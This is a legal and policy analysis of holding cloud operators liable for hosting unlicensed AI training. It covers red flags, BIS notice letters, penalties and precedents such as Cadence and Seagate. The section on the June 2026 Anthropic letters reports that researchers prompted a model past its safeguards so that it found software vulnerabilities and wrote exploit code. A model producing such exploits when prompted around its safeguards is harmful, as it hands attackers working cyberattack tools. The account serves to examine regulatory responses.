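The Netherlands Court of Audit used interviews and questionnaires to study how anti-money laundering checks affect bank customers. Its English summary, *Anti-money laundering checks have serious consequences for citizens* (2026), reports that some religious institutions and politically prominent people could not open accounts, lost existing ones, or could not send money abroad. Banks questioned mosques about the purpose of transactions that involved neither cash nor foreign transfers, but the Catholic and Protestant churches in the study did not face such questions.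 Most restaurants, bars and similar businesses had few complaints even though their sector is also high-risk, so risk alone does not seem to explain who was inconvenienced.

The auditors also found that 61.8 per cent of the bank reports they examined concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, a disproportionately high share. They treated this as a possible sign of discrimination, not proof of it. They could not explain the disproportion and did not investigate the banks themselves.

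A cloud operator might likewise decide that foreign start-ups are not worth the trouble. It would lose little by refusing them while chips are scarce.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

A cloud operator should be able to clear most of its false alarms quickly, because it could match a licence number to a customer in minutes. Banks have no similar register of licensed money. An operator also has few customers of this size and can telephone each of them, whereas a large bank has to leave most of its monitoring to software.

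Other differences make cloud flags more dangerous than bank flags. A business that loses its bank account can usually apply to many other banks, but only a few companies can supply thousands of connected chips. If they all adopt the same flag, one false alarm could shut a developer out of the market. Banks also produce millions of reports that a regulator could in principle learn from. Five violators a year would be too few to show which cloud flags work, so operators would depend more on staged tests.

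If a single unlicensed run could cause great harm, a legislature might accept far more false alarms per violator than it would for money laundering. That is a good argument for asking more customers about their licences, but a much weaker one for suspending them, because 98 per cent of alerts would still be false however serious the offence is.

### Who bears the false alarms

Flags based on headquarters are the most contentious. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 customers are headquartered in a country of concern, and one of the five violators is among them. These customers violate the rules at more than twice the rate of the others, but a flag on headquarters would still catch 999 innocent companies to find one violator, and would miss the other four. Such a flag can also quickly expand to cover more cases. FIU-the Netherlands reports that when one money transfer company designated two more countries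 as high risk, it had to retrospectively report all transactions connected with them.

The location of a customer's headquarters can be part of what makes a transaction unlawful under export law, but it doesn't show whether the customer has permission under a training licence. Enforcers would still defend using it as a red flag because it is easy to verify, export law already depends on it, and a company abroad is harder to punish afterwards. The Netherlands Court of Audit accepts that treating groups differently may be justifiable if the approach demonstrably works and reflects actual risk, which nobody has shown for Dutch banks. An operator could use the location of headquarters to decide which ownership records to request and which export rules to check, but leave it out of the licence inquiry. The operator should not consider an engineer's nationality or surname in either case.

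Legitimate start-ups and universities would trigger many identity flags. A start-up may have a new company registration, a bare website and a founder's flat as its address. A university may have a dozen departments sharing one account, or one project spread over several accounts. Small operators would also find compliance harder to afford. In GAO's study, the three smallest institutions spent about 2 per cent of their operating expenses on compliance, against about 0.6 per cent for the three largest. An operator that cannot afford to investigate a flag may refuse the customer instead.

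Enforcers answer that a shell company looks exactly like a start-up, and that evaders would soon claim any exemption for academic research. Those objections rule out a blanket exemption, but operators could still accept different evidence from start-ups and universities. A start-up could offer a letter from its investors in place of a trading history, and a university could name one office that answers for all its departments. Few start-ups or universities will rent $30 million worth of chips, and those that do can be expected to provide a licence number.

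Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection to questioning customers here than in banking, because the operator may be developing competing models. From the size and timing of a customer's training run, it could work out when a rival's next product is due. Enforcers can respond that the operator already knows how many chip-hours the customer uses, and that a licence number reveals almost nothing more. That response covers only narrow questions, so a customer's refusal to describe its training method should not count against it. Operators should also keep the answers from their own AI developers, and the law could penalise them for using the information for anything but compliance.

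The last dispute is about whether to publish the red flags. Operators and customers need to know in advance what will count against them, but evaders could use the same list to avoid detection. Some bank customers evade the published $10,000 threshold by splitting their deposits, but the splitting itself leaves a pattern. Among banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that sorted alerts by type, this pattern accounted for about 18 per cent of alerts. FinCEN routinely publishes descriptions of criminal methods, and issued twelve such alerts, notices and analyses in the 2025 fiscal year.

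Enforcers could reasonably withhold some details from the public, such as the exact classifier score that triggers an alert or the dates of audits. A regulator can share these privately with operators, but it should not penalise an operator for missing a sign the operator was never told about.

### Criteria for a fair flag

A flag should meet four conditions before an operator can be liable for ignoring it.

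| Condition | A flag that meets it | A flag that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can observe it in normal business | Chip-hours on the customer's bill far exceed the run it declared | The customer's code contains a training program |
| It is tied to the violation | The customer will not say which licence covers its run | The customer's founder was born in China |
| An innocent customer can answer it | Usage contradicts the stated purpose, and the customer can correct the statement | The customer "seemed evasive" on the telephone |
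| The regulator published it in advance | The rule listed it before the customer started work | Guidance listed it after the run had finished |

Some red flags are useful for deciding when to verify a customer's identity, even though they are a poor basis for a penalty. For example, an operator can easily see that a customer has given a home address, and an honest founder can explain it, but the address is only loosely connected with unlicensed training.

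The regulator should publish each flag with its measured false-alarm rate, broken down by type of customer, and withdraw the flag if that rate later proves much higher. Operators would have to supply the data, including how many flagged customers produced a valid licence. The regulator should also give operators feedback, which banks do not get. A compliance officer who learns that 199 of the last 200 alerts came from licensed developers can improve the question before sending it to the next 200 flagged customers.

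## Giving an operator individual notice

A regulator that already knows which customer is training without a licence can write to the cloud operator and name the customer, without waiting for the operator to notice a red flag. BIS can similarly use an "is informed" notice to notify a company that a specified transaction needs a licence, whatever the company knew before. In June 2026 the US government used one against Anthropic, and two of the world's most capable AI models went offline within hours.

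### How a notice replaces knowledge

Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports according to who will use an item and for what. Many of its sections impose licence requirements in two ways. Paragraph (a) of section 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" that an item is going to a forbidden use, such as a supercomputer in China. Under paragraph (b), BIS can inform a company that a specific export to a certain end user needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of the same uses. The exporter's own opinion of its customer is then irrelevant, much as it is under the EU's "informed" trigger.

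An enforcer then has to prove only that BIS gave the notice, that it covered the transaction and that the company had no licence. The manager who filed his analyst's report and let the run finish could dispute whether he had avoided the truth. If a regulator had already notified his company about that customer, the dispute would not affect whether the company broke the rule. The company could still argue about scope, for instance whether a newly formed subsidiary was the customer in the notice.

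Under section 744.23, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration must give the notice or direct someone else to give it. The notice can be oral if a signed version follows within two working days. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), each letter specifies which items or activities need a licence, how BIS will review applications and how to apply. The guidance does not mention reasons, an end date or an appeal.

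A notice binds only its recipient, so a competitor that has not received one may keep supplying the same customer unless it has knowledge of a forbidden use. Section 744.23 states that the absence of a notice from BIS does not excuse a company from complying with paragraph (a).

Because BIS has not treated renting out computing power as an export, a notice about chips might not cover a rental. But BIS can also give notice about US persons' activities, which need not involve an export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), these controls have covered support for certain foreign military-intelligence uses since January 2021. BIS could therefore probably tell an American cloud operator that it needs a licence to keep serving a named customer if the risk concerned weapons or military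 intelligence. It could not use this power just because the customer lacked a training licence.

### Weaker letters

BIS also sends companies warnings that do not impose a licence requirement. Its 2024 guidance, which is mainly about goods reaching Russia through other countries, describes three types of these warnings alongside the "is informed" letter.

| Communication | What BIS tells the company | What the company should do | Effect on "knowledge" |
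|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-list letter | Certain foreign parties may be diverting goods, whether or not the company deals with them | Check for red flags and resolve any it finds | None automatically, but the company can no longer say it had never heard of the party |
| Project Guardian request | A party or product to look out for | Refuse or suspend a matching order and contact BIS | BIS counts it as knowledge of a high probability that a violation may occur |
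| Red-flag letter | An existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item | Resolve the red flag with further checks before filling an order | The same as a Project Guardian request |
| "Is informed" letter | A specified transaction needs a licence | Apply, and wait for the answer | The licence requirement no longer depends on it |

A supplier-list letter contains little information about any one company on the list. WilmerHale's *BIS Sets Higher KYC Standards for Companies and Universities* (2024) describes letters that each listed more than 600 suspect foreign parties, drawn from commercially available data.

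A red-flag letter is more specific, but BIS may overstate its effect. Knowledge under the EAR requires awareness of a high probability that a violation will occur, not just awareness that one "may" occur. A company that investigated such a letter and honestly concluded that the customer had reformed would have a fair argument that it lacked knowledge, but a company that read the letter and shipped the next order anyway would have almost no such argument.

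BIS expects the first company to have positive evidence that the customer has stopped, and a record of how it verified this and why it went ahead. Ignoring the letter is an aggravating factor in a later enforcement case. Voluntary help with a Project Guardian request counts in a company's favour, even in an unrelated case.

Red-flag letters would suit a licensing body well, because it knows who has a licence but may not know what a company is doing with its rented chips. It could write to tell the operator that a customer has no licence, which is the one fact the operator cannot learn from its own measurements. The licensing body could save binding notices for cases where it also had evidence of the training.

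### Notices to chip companies

Before 2026, the best-known notices concerned chips. In August 2022, the US government informed Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips needed licences for China and Russia, and AMD received a similar notice about its MI250. The notices served as a stopgap until that October, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced general, published controls on advanced chips.

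The 2025 letters were less clearly a step towards a rule. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing controls. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In May BIS sent letters to suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, restricting sales to China. These companies' right to serve their Chinese customers then depended on trade talks between the two governments, which did not include them, until BIS withdrew the letters about six weeks later, in early July.

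### The Anthropic letters

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

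At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried in News Times, quotes its main requirement. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

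Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, believed the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, is the notice power for military-intelligence uses. Reuters reported that Lutnick feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models, while Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports are consistent if Lutnick named a danger but gave no evidence for it.

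Officials gave a fuller account outside the letter. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a grave flaw, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness".

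Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, it complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that if such a bypass justified withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. It later tested other models and found that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

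On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick questions that a published decision might have answered (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to rescind the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for identifying emerging technologies.

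The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable 5 restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and public access returned the next day.

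By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. It had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane found no criteria in Lutnick's letter for restoring the requirement, and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

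In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that the June order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it. He explained that an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Imposing a licence requirement on a company can therefore involve fewer departments than deciding its application. Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, but that another part of the Commerce Department was responsible for assessing models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

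### Whether using a model exports it

The notice was valid only if giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that position novel. The position conflicts with the reasoning of the three cloud advisory opinions, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act on the assumption that BIS lacked power over remote access.

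Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under the regulations, letting a foreign national in the United States use something is a "deemed export" only if doing so releases technology or source code to that person. A Fable user receives answers to questions but never sees the model's weights or code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

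According to the essay, the government will probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on many of another model's answers. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, access may be nearly as good as possession. But the EAR do not treat sharing a program's object code, the version a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, giving someone access to a model would not be a deemed export either.

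Rozenshtein considers a theory more favourable to the government, that the EAR define technology broadly enough to include some individual answers, such as one containing information necessary to develop controlled software for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's order was about the models, not particular answers.

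The order's reach is also hard to reconcile with section 744.22. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* ties that section to listed countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and a software engineer in Toronto has no evident connection with any of them. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

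A court may never settle the question in this case. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the court much less to decide, and no ruling is known.

Both of the government's theories are weaker for rented chips. A model's answers can carry controlled information or help a rival copy the model, but running programs on an H100 does not reveal how to manufacture one. A cloud operator would therefore have a better case than Anthropic against a notice that treated a rental as an export, but a worse case against a notice about services by US persons, because the power to regulate those services does not require an export.

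### What operators would gain and lose

A notice could spare a cloud operator most of the work of resolving a red flag. The compliance officer in the earlier example took twelve days to go from an engineer's remark to a suspension, and was still unsure whether the run would exceed the threshold. If the licensing body had named the customer on day 20, the officer could have stopped the job that evening.

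An operator would also find it easier to comply than Anthropic did, because it can suspend one account of 4,000 chips without affecting its other customers. It could lose that advantage if the notice described its target by nationality. A ban on "training by foreign persons", for example, would require the operator to find out who was giving instructions to each customer's machines. Under a ninety-minute deadline, it might have to shut down far more than the regulator intended.

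The main limitation of individual notice is that somebody has to tell the government first. Fable 5 was on public sale, and an outside company found the flaw within three days. An unlicensed training run has no public users or outside testers, so the operator may be the only company with any evidence of it. Notices can therefore supplement, but not replace, a duty to ask very large customers for a licence.

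If only one operator received notice, the customer could also move to another. A licensing body could prevent this by notifying every operator able to host a training run of that size, since there are few of them.

If an order is kept secret, other companies have to guess at its contents. The public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained the letter, but another recipient might prefer to say nothing, or a confidentiality clause might forbid it to speak. Fable was also available through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and many businesses had built it into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised these businesses to search for any tool that might still send requests to the suspended models, including tools that switched to the newest model automatically.

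A cloud operator's customer would notice at once that its chips had stopped, and could sue for breach of contract if the operator could not explain why. At $3.50 per chip-hour, 4,000 chips cost $336,000 a day, so a suspension as long as Anthropic's eighteen days would put about $6 million of rent in dispute. Spencer Fane recommends that AI contracts state who bears such losses.

Negotiation is a poor substitute for an appeal. Anthropic, which investors valued at more than $900 billion, met with officials almost every day. A small operator could not expect the same attention. It might not want to contest a notice anyway, since most of the harm from a mistaken one falls on the customer, and the operator's safest course is to obey and rent the chips to somebody else. If only the recipient could appeal, the right would therefore go largely unused.

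BIS can issue a private letter without first inviting public comments, which is why letters are usually defended as faster. It can also put a published rule into force before comments arrive. Its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day of publication, and the public had 60 days from then to respond. Such a rule takes longer to draft than a letter, but it binds all competitors equally. Individual notices are better suited to a named customer, because a public announcement might give the customer time to move its model.

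### Terms for a training-licence notice

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks a trusted process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. A law that let a licensing body send notices to cloud operators could provide some of both. The periods in the last column are only suggestions.

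| Term | The order of 12 June | A notice to a cloud operator |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Two models, and every foreign person in the world | One customer, with its accounts and the job in question |
| Required action | Obtain a licence before giving access | Pause the job, keep its files and accept no new orders from the customer |
| Reasons | Two legal powers and a general risk | The result of the licence search and the evidence that the job is a large training run |
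| Duration | Until further notice | Fourteen days, renewable only with fresh reasons |
| Protection for complying | None reported | No liability to the customer for obeying in good faith |
| Review | A licence application, which section 744.22 presumes BIS will refuse | A decision within five working days by an official who did not issue the notice, then a court |

Pausing is better than terminating because the customer can resume training from the last saved copy of the model. If the notice turns out to be wrong, a fourteen-day pause will have cost about $4.7 million in idle chips, but the customer will still have the model. The law should specify who pays. If the customer did have a licence, the licensing body made the mistake, and there is a good case for public compensation.

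The customer should also receive the notice, with the reasons, and be able to challenge it. If a warning might prompt the customer to copy the model and leave, the operator could pause the job first and deliver the notice an hour later. The licensing body could summarise any evidence that may come from intelligence sources the government will not reveal, but it has no reason to withhold the result of a licence search, which is usually what an innocent customer needs to correct.

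Protection for complying with a notice should cover only the pause, not the operator's earlier conduct. An operator that never asked a $30 million customer about its licence should not escape a fine because the licensing body found the customer first. But a notice that arrives on day 20 does not prove that the operator should have known on day 5. If the licensing body also wants the customer's account records, it should send a legal order for them with the notice, because US privacy law generally prevents the operator from handing them over voluntarily.

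Deadlines should depend on how close the training run is to finishing. A notice that reaches a small operator late on a Friday afternoon may go unread until Monday. Over the weekend, 4,000 chips would perform roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, only 4 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP threshold. In most cases the operator could therefore have a working day to check that the notice is genuine and names the right account. A ninety-minute deadline would make sense only in the last days of a run, and the licensing body would then have to telephone the operator.

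## Proving a case and setting the penalty

When an operator ignores a binding notice, nobody has to prove what it believed. In other cases, the state of mind that must be proved depends on the penalty. Under US export law, a criminal conviction requires willfulness, but BIS can often impose a civil fine on a company that did not know it was breaking the law. The main exceptions are rules that require "knowledge", which include most of the rules that could apply to cloud operators.

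### Willfulness for crimes, less for fines

Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant violated export law willfully. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew its conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Willful blindness can establish knowledge of the facts, but prosecutors still need evidence that the defendant knew its conduct was illegal. A manager who was sure a training run was unlicensed, but sincerely thought that only the developer could be breaking the law, would have a defence.

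In a civil case, BIS only has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred, and many export rules do not mention state of mind. The leading appeals court decision is the D.C. Circuit's *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). In 1985 Iran Air bought three American-made signal generators from a German supplier, whose invoice left out the usual warning against diverting them. The airline shipped them to Iran without the required US licence. An administrative judge dismissed the case because nobody had shown that Iran Air knowingly broke the law. The Commerce Department overruled him and imposed a $100,000 fine, the maximum at the time.

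The D.C. Circuit agreed that the department could fine an unwitting violator, because the statute required knowledge or willfulness for criminal penalties but mentioned neither for civil ones. But it cancelled the fine because the department had not explained why an inadvertent mistake deserved the maximum. A company's knowledge can therefore affect the size of a fine even when it does not affect liability.

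In that case, one paragraph of the regulation prohibited re-exporting American equipment without authorisation. The next prohibited exporting it from the United States "with the knowledge" that somebody would re-export it. Only the second required proof of knowledge. The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies also requires knowledge, and Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter must have it "at the time of the transaction". An enforcer would therefore have to show what the exporter learned and when.

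Such proof can succeed for some transactions and fail for others. The US Treasury fined Epsilon, an electronics company, over 39 shipments of car audio and video equipment to the United Arab Emirates that the company allegedly knew, or should have known, were meant for Iran. According to US Trade Monitor's *Appeals Court Says That Actual Arrival In Iran Is Not Necessary* (2017), the appeals court held that the Treasury had not justified its findings on five of the shipments.

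*Iran Air* is a less secure precedent than it looks. The court deferred to the department's reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024, though it left earlier decisions based on it standing. Congress had also replaced the statute in 2018. But the D.C. Circuit relied on *Iran Air* again when the parcel company FedEx challenged strict liability for aiding someone else's violation, and JD Supra reports that FedEx lost under the current law. The court applied a lenient test in that case, asking only whether the department had clearly exceeded its powers.

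FedEx's defeat shows a risk in drafting a training-licence law. If the law prohibits "knowingly hosting" an unlicensed run but separately prohibits "aiding" one without mentioning knowledge, an enforcer could fine an innocent operator for aiding the run. The word "knowingly" would then protect few operators. The aiding clause should also require knowledge, unless the legislature wants strict liability.

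The enforcer must also prove that there was no licence. In *Iran Air*, the government conceded that in a criminal case it might have to show that nobody had obtained one, not just that the airline hadn't. A complete register of training licences, searchable by parent company and by project, would make this much easier.

### How large the penalty can be

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets these maximum penalties for each violation:

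| | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | A fine of $1 million | A fine of $1 million, 20 years in prison, or both |
| Civil | $374,474 (the 2025 figure, adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | The same |

BIS can also bar a company from taking part in US exports. For a cloud operator that needs new American chips every year, this could be worse than any fine.

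If a licensing law copied the civil maximum, the operator in the opening case could be fined up to $60 million, twice its $30 million contract. In the earlier example of an operator's incentives, a penalty of that size with a 50 per cent chance of detection was too small to make the operator check its customer. The maximum might be higher if "value" meant the value of the chips rather than the rent. At an assumed $25,000 each, 4,000 chips are worth $100 million, so the maximum would be $200 million. A licensing law should specify whether "value" means the rent or the value of the chips.

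### How ignored warning signs become evidence

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells hardware and software for designing chips. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes how Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, for about five years after BIS blacklisted the university.

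Different departments had different evidence of this. Sales staff invited CSCC's people to training events in letters addressed to the university. One salesman's expense report named the customer as CSCC in one place and as the university in two others. Engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate, and a technician described one site as a "military based campus". A credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC online in English. A regional vice-president told colleagues that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputers, which were the reason the university was blacklisted.

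Some employees did more than overlook these signs. In May 2015, one told colleagues to be careful what they called the customer because the subject was "too sensitive". According to Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence’s $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks*, at least one employee told others to use "CSCC" in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters. Cadence had one export control officer at the time.

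Cadence's American lawyers found the red flags in September 2020, when a rule change prompted them to check more thoroughly, and they stopped the sales. Cadence then transferred CSCC's software and chip designs to a related company, Phytium, which one employee called "the same customer". BIS treated that transfer as a further violation. An operator that suspends a suspicious account but lets a sister company take over the contract would make the same mistake.

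Cadence admitted the conduct, agreed to a civil penalty of $95.3 million, and agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) puts the total, including criminal penalties and forfeiture, at more than $140.6 million. BIS credited part of the civil penalty against the criminal one, so adding the two would count that part twice.

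The order covers almost the whole range of fault. The guilty plea concerned deliberate wrongdoing, which *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* (Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues) attributes to a few employees of the subsidiary. Fifty-eight of the 61 civil charges alleged that Cadence had reason to know of a violation. The other three, which alleged no knowledge, arose because gaps in Cadence's systems had let three customers keep downloading software after BIS blacklisted them.

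BIS also described the required knowledge loosely. In one passage it accused the subsidiary of having reason to know who the customer was, "or awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence". The second phrase is closer to negligence than to awareness of a high probability. Because Cadence settled, no court decided whether BIS can apply the definition of knowledge so broadly, and operators can't count on a narrower reading.

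In August 2020 BIS extended its controls on the Chinese company Huawei to some products made outside the United States. Seagate makes hard drives, and its two competitors stopped selling them to Huawei. According to WTTL's *Seagate Fined $300 Million for Huawei Violations*, Seagate announced in September that it would keep selling, became Huawei's only hard-drive supplier and later signed a three-year cooperation agreement with it. Seagate knew who its customer was, so any mistake it made was about whether the new rule covered its drives, and its competitors' withdrawal was a conspicuous sign that it did. A cloud operator should be similarly wary of a large customer that two competitors have just turned away.

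JD Supra reports that BIS charged Seagate with 429 violations involving about 7.4 million hard drives, which Constantine Cannon (2023) values at more than $1 billion. Seagate admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million, which BIS estimated was more than twice its profit from the sales. The settlement also included audits and a suspended five-year ban on exporting. AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* reports that Seagate could pay in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years.

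Amazon's case involved sanctions instead of export controls, and its automated customer screening was at fault. OFAC (2020), the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, announced a settlement in July 2020 over goods and services Amazon provided to sanctioned people and to customers in Crimea, Iran and Syria. According to Mondaq's *Amazon Settles OFAC Sanctions Violations* (2020), the screening failed to flag listed people even when their names were spelled correctly, and Amazon shipped orders to Iranian embassies. The published accounts do not suggest that staff noticed these orders and let them through.

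The orders were worth about $269,000, but each violation carried its own maximum penalty, and these totaled more than $1 billion. Amazon paid $134,523. Willkie (2020) explains that OFAC settled for half the value of the transactions because Amazon had reported the violations itself and they were not egregious. OFAC also credited Amazon for improving its screening.

| | Cadence | Seagate | Amazon |
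|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the sales | $45.3 million | More than $1 billion | About $269,000 |
| What staff knew | Many knew of links to the university, and some concealed them | Who the customer was, and that BIS had tightened the rules | No reported knowledge of individual violations |
| Civil penalty | $95.3 million | $300 million | $134,523 |
| Penalty as a share of sales | About 210% | Less than 30% | 50% |

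Penalties, measured as a share of sales, do not consistently rise with fault. Seagate paid a smaller share of its sales than Amazon did, although Amazon's violations look more like oversights. These settlements were negotiated under two different bodies of law, so they are a poor basis for predicting what an operator would pay. They are better evidence of what investigators look for, which in Cadence's case was expense reports, credit checks and records of maintenance visits that nobody had written with export control in mind.

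### No case against a cloud operator yet

There is no known US enforcement action from 2025 or 2026 against a cloud operator over AI computing power. The AI court cases so far concern hardware. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five federal prosecutions over attempts to move Nvidia equipment into China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that prosecutors accuse the owner of a California technology company of helping to smuggle servers.

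A smuggling case depends on where a machine went. In a cloud case the machine may never move, so the enforcer would have to rely much more on what the operator understood about the customer's work. No court has decided whether power readings or a classifier's alert can establish that understanding, whether a promise of confidentiality justifies not asking questions, or how to value a rental when setting a fine.

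The November 2026 rule makes a first case more likely, especially after 17 February 2027, the licence deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects involving remote access by such companies. BIS might therefore try to penalise some past arrangements, and an operator would presumably answer that the 2009 advisory opinion had allowed them.

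### When each department knows a part

In a large cloud company, perhaps no single employee knows all the facts that the company holds. The billing department may know how many chip-hours a customer has used, the engineers may know that the job is training, and a salesperson may know that there is no licence.

The best-known authority for adding together what different employees know is *United States v. Bank of New England*, decided by a federal appeals court in Boston in 1987. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If three employees each knew part of the reporting requirement and together knew all of it, so did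 the bank. The jury convicted the bank of 31 violations, and it was fined $1.24 million.

The appeals court approved the instruction because companies divide knowledge among their employees as they divide work. Without it, a company could avoid liability by keeping information in separate departments. But the jury could not combine employees' intentions the way it could combine their knowledge. It had to find either that an employee had acted willfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

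Critics object that the collective knowledge theory can attribute a guilty mind to a company whose employees were all innocent. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view in 2010, in a fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation. It held that a company does not "know" its claim for payment is false merely because different employees know facts that together would show it. Some commentators also think the Boston court did not need the theory, because the evidence of the bank's indifference was strong enough without it.

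The objection is especially strong under export law, because staff who never put the facts together have not consciously disregarded them. BIS seems to have been careful about this in the Cadence order. It argued that sales and engineering each had enough information to know the truth, rather than relying on what the two groups knew in combination. It made a weaker claim about the finance staff and managers, that what they knew should have prompted further checks.

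Combining what different employees know also cannot turn a suspicion into knowledge. If the engineers know that a job is training but the salesperson only guesses that it has no licence, the company still has only a guess about the licence. A licensing law could avoid much of this dispute by requiring operators to appoint one person to review the bills, support requests and licence inquiries of every customer above the size threshold. The enforcer could then fine an operator that appointed nobody without relying on a theory of collective knowledge.

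### The records that would decide a case

An investigator in an unlicensed-training case would probably ask for these records first:

| Record | What it could prove | How it could help the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Order form and customer declarations | What the customer said the job was | The answers were specific and plausible |
| Invoices and usage forecasts | The size of the job, and when the operator could see it | The total stayed below the threshold |
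| Capacity plans | Engineers designed the cluster for training | The plan was for inference |
| Alert logs | When the operator noticed something, and who saw it | Most alerts of this kind turned out to be false |
| Closed inquiries | Staff closed the case without an answer | Staff asked, and believed a false document |
| Sales messages and call notes | Staff suspected that there was no licence, or avoided asking | Staff asked for the licence number |
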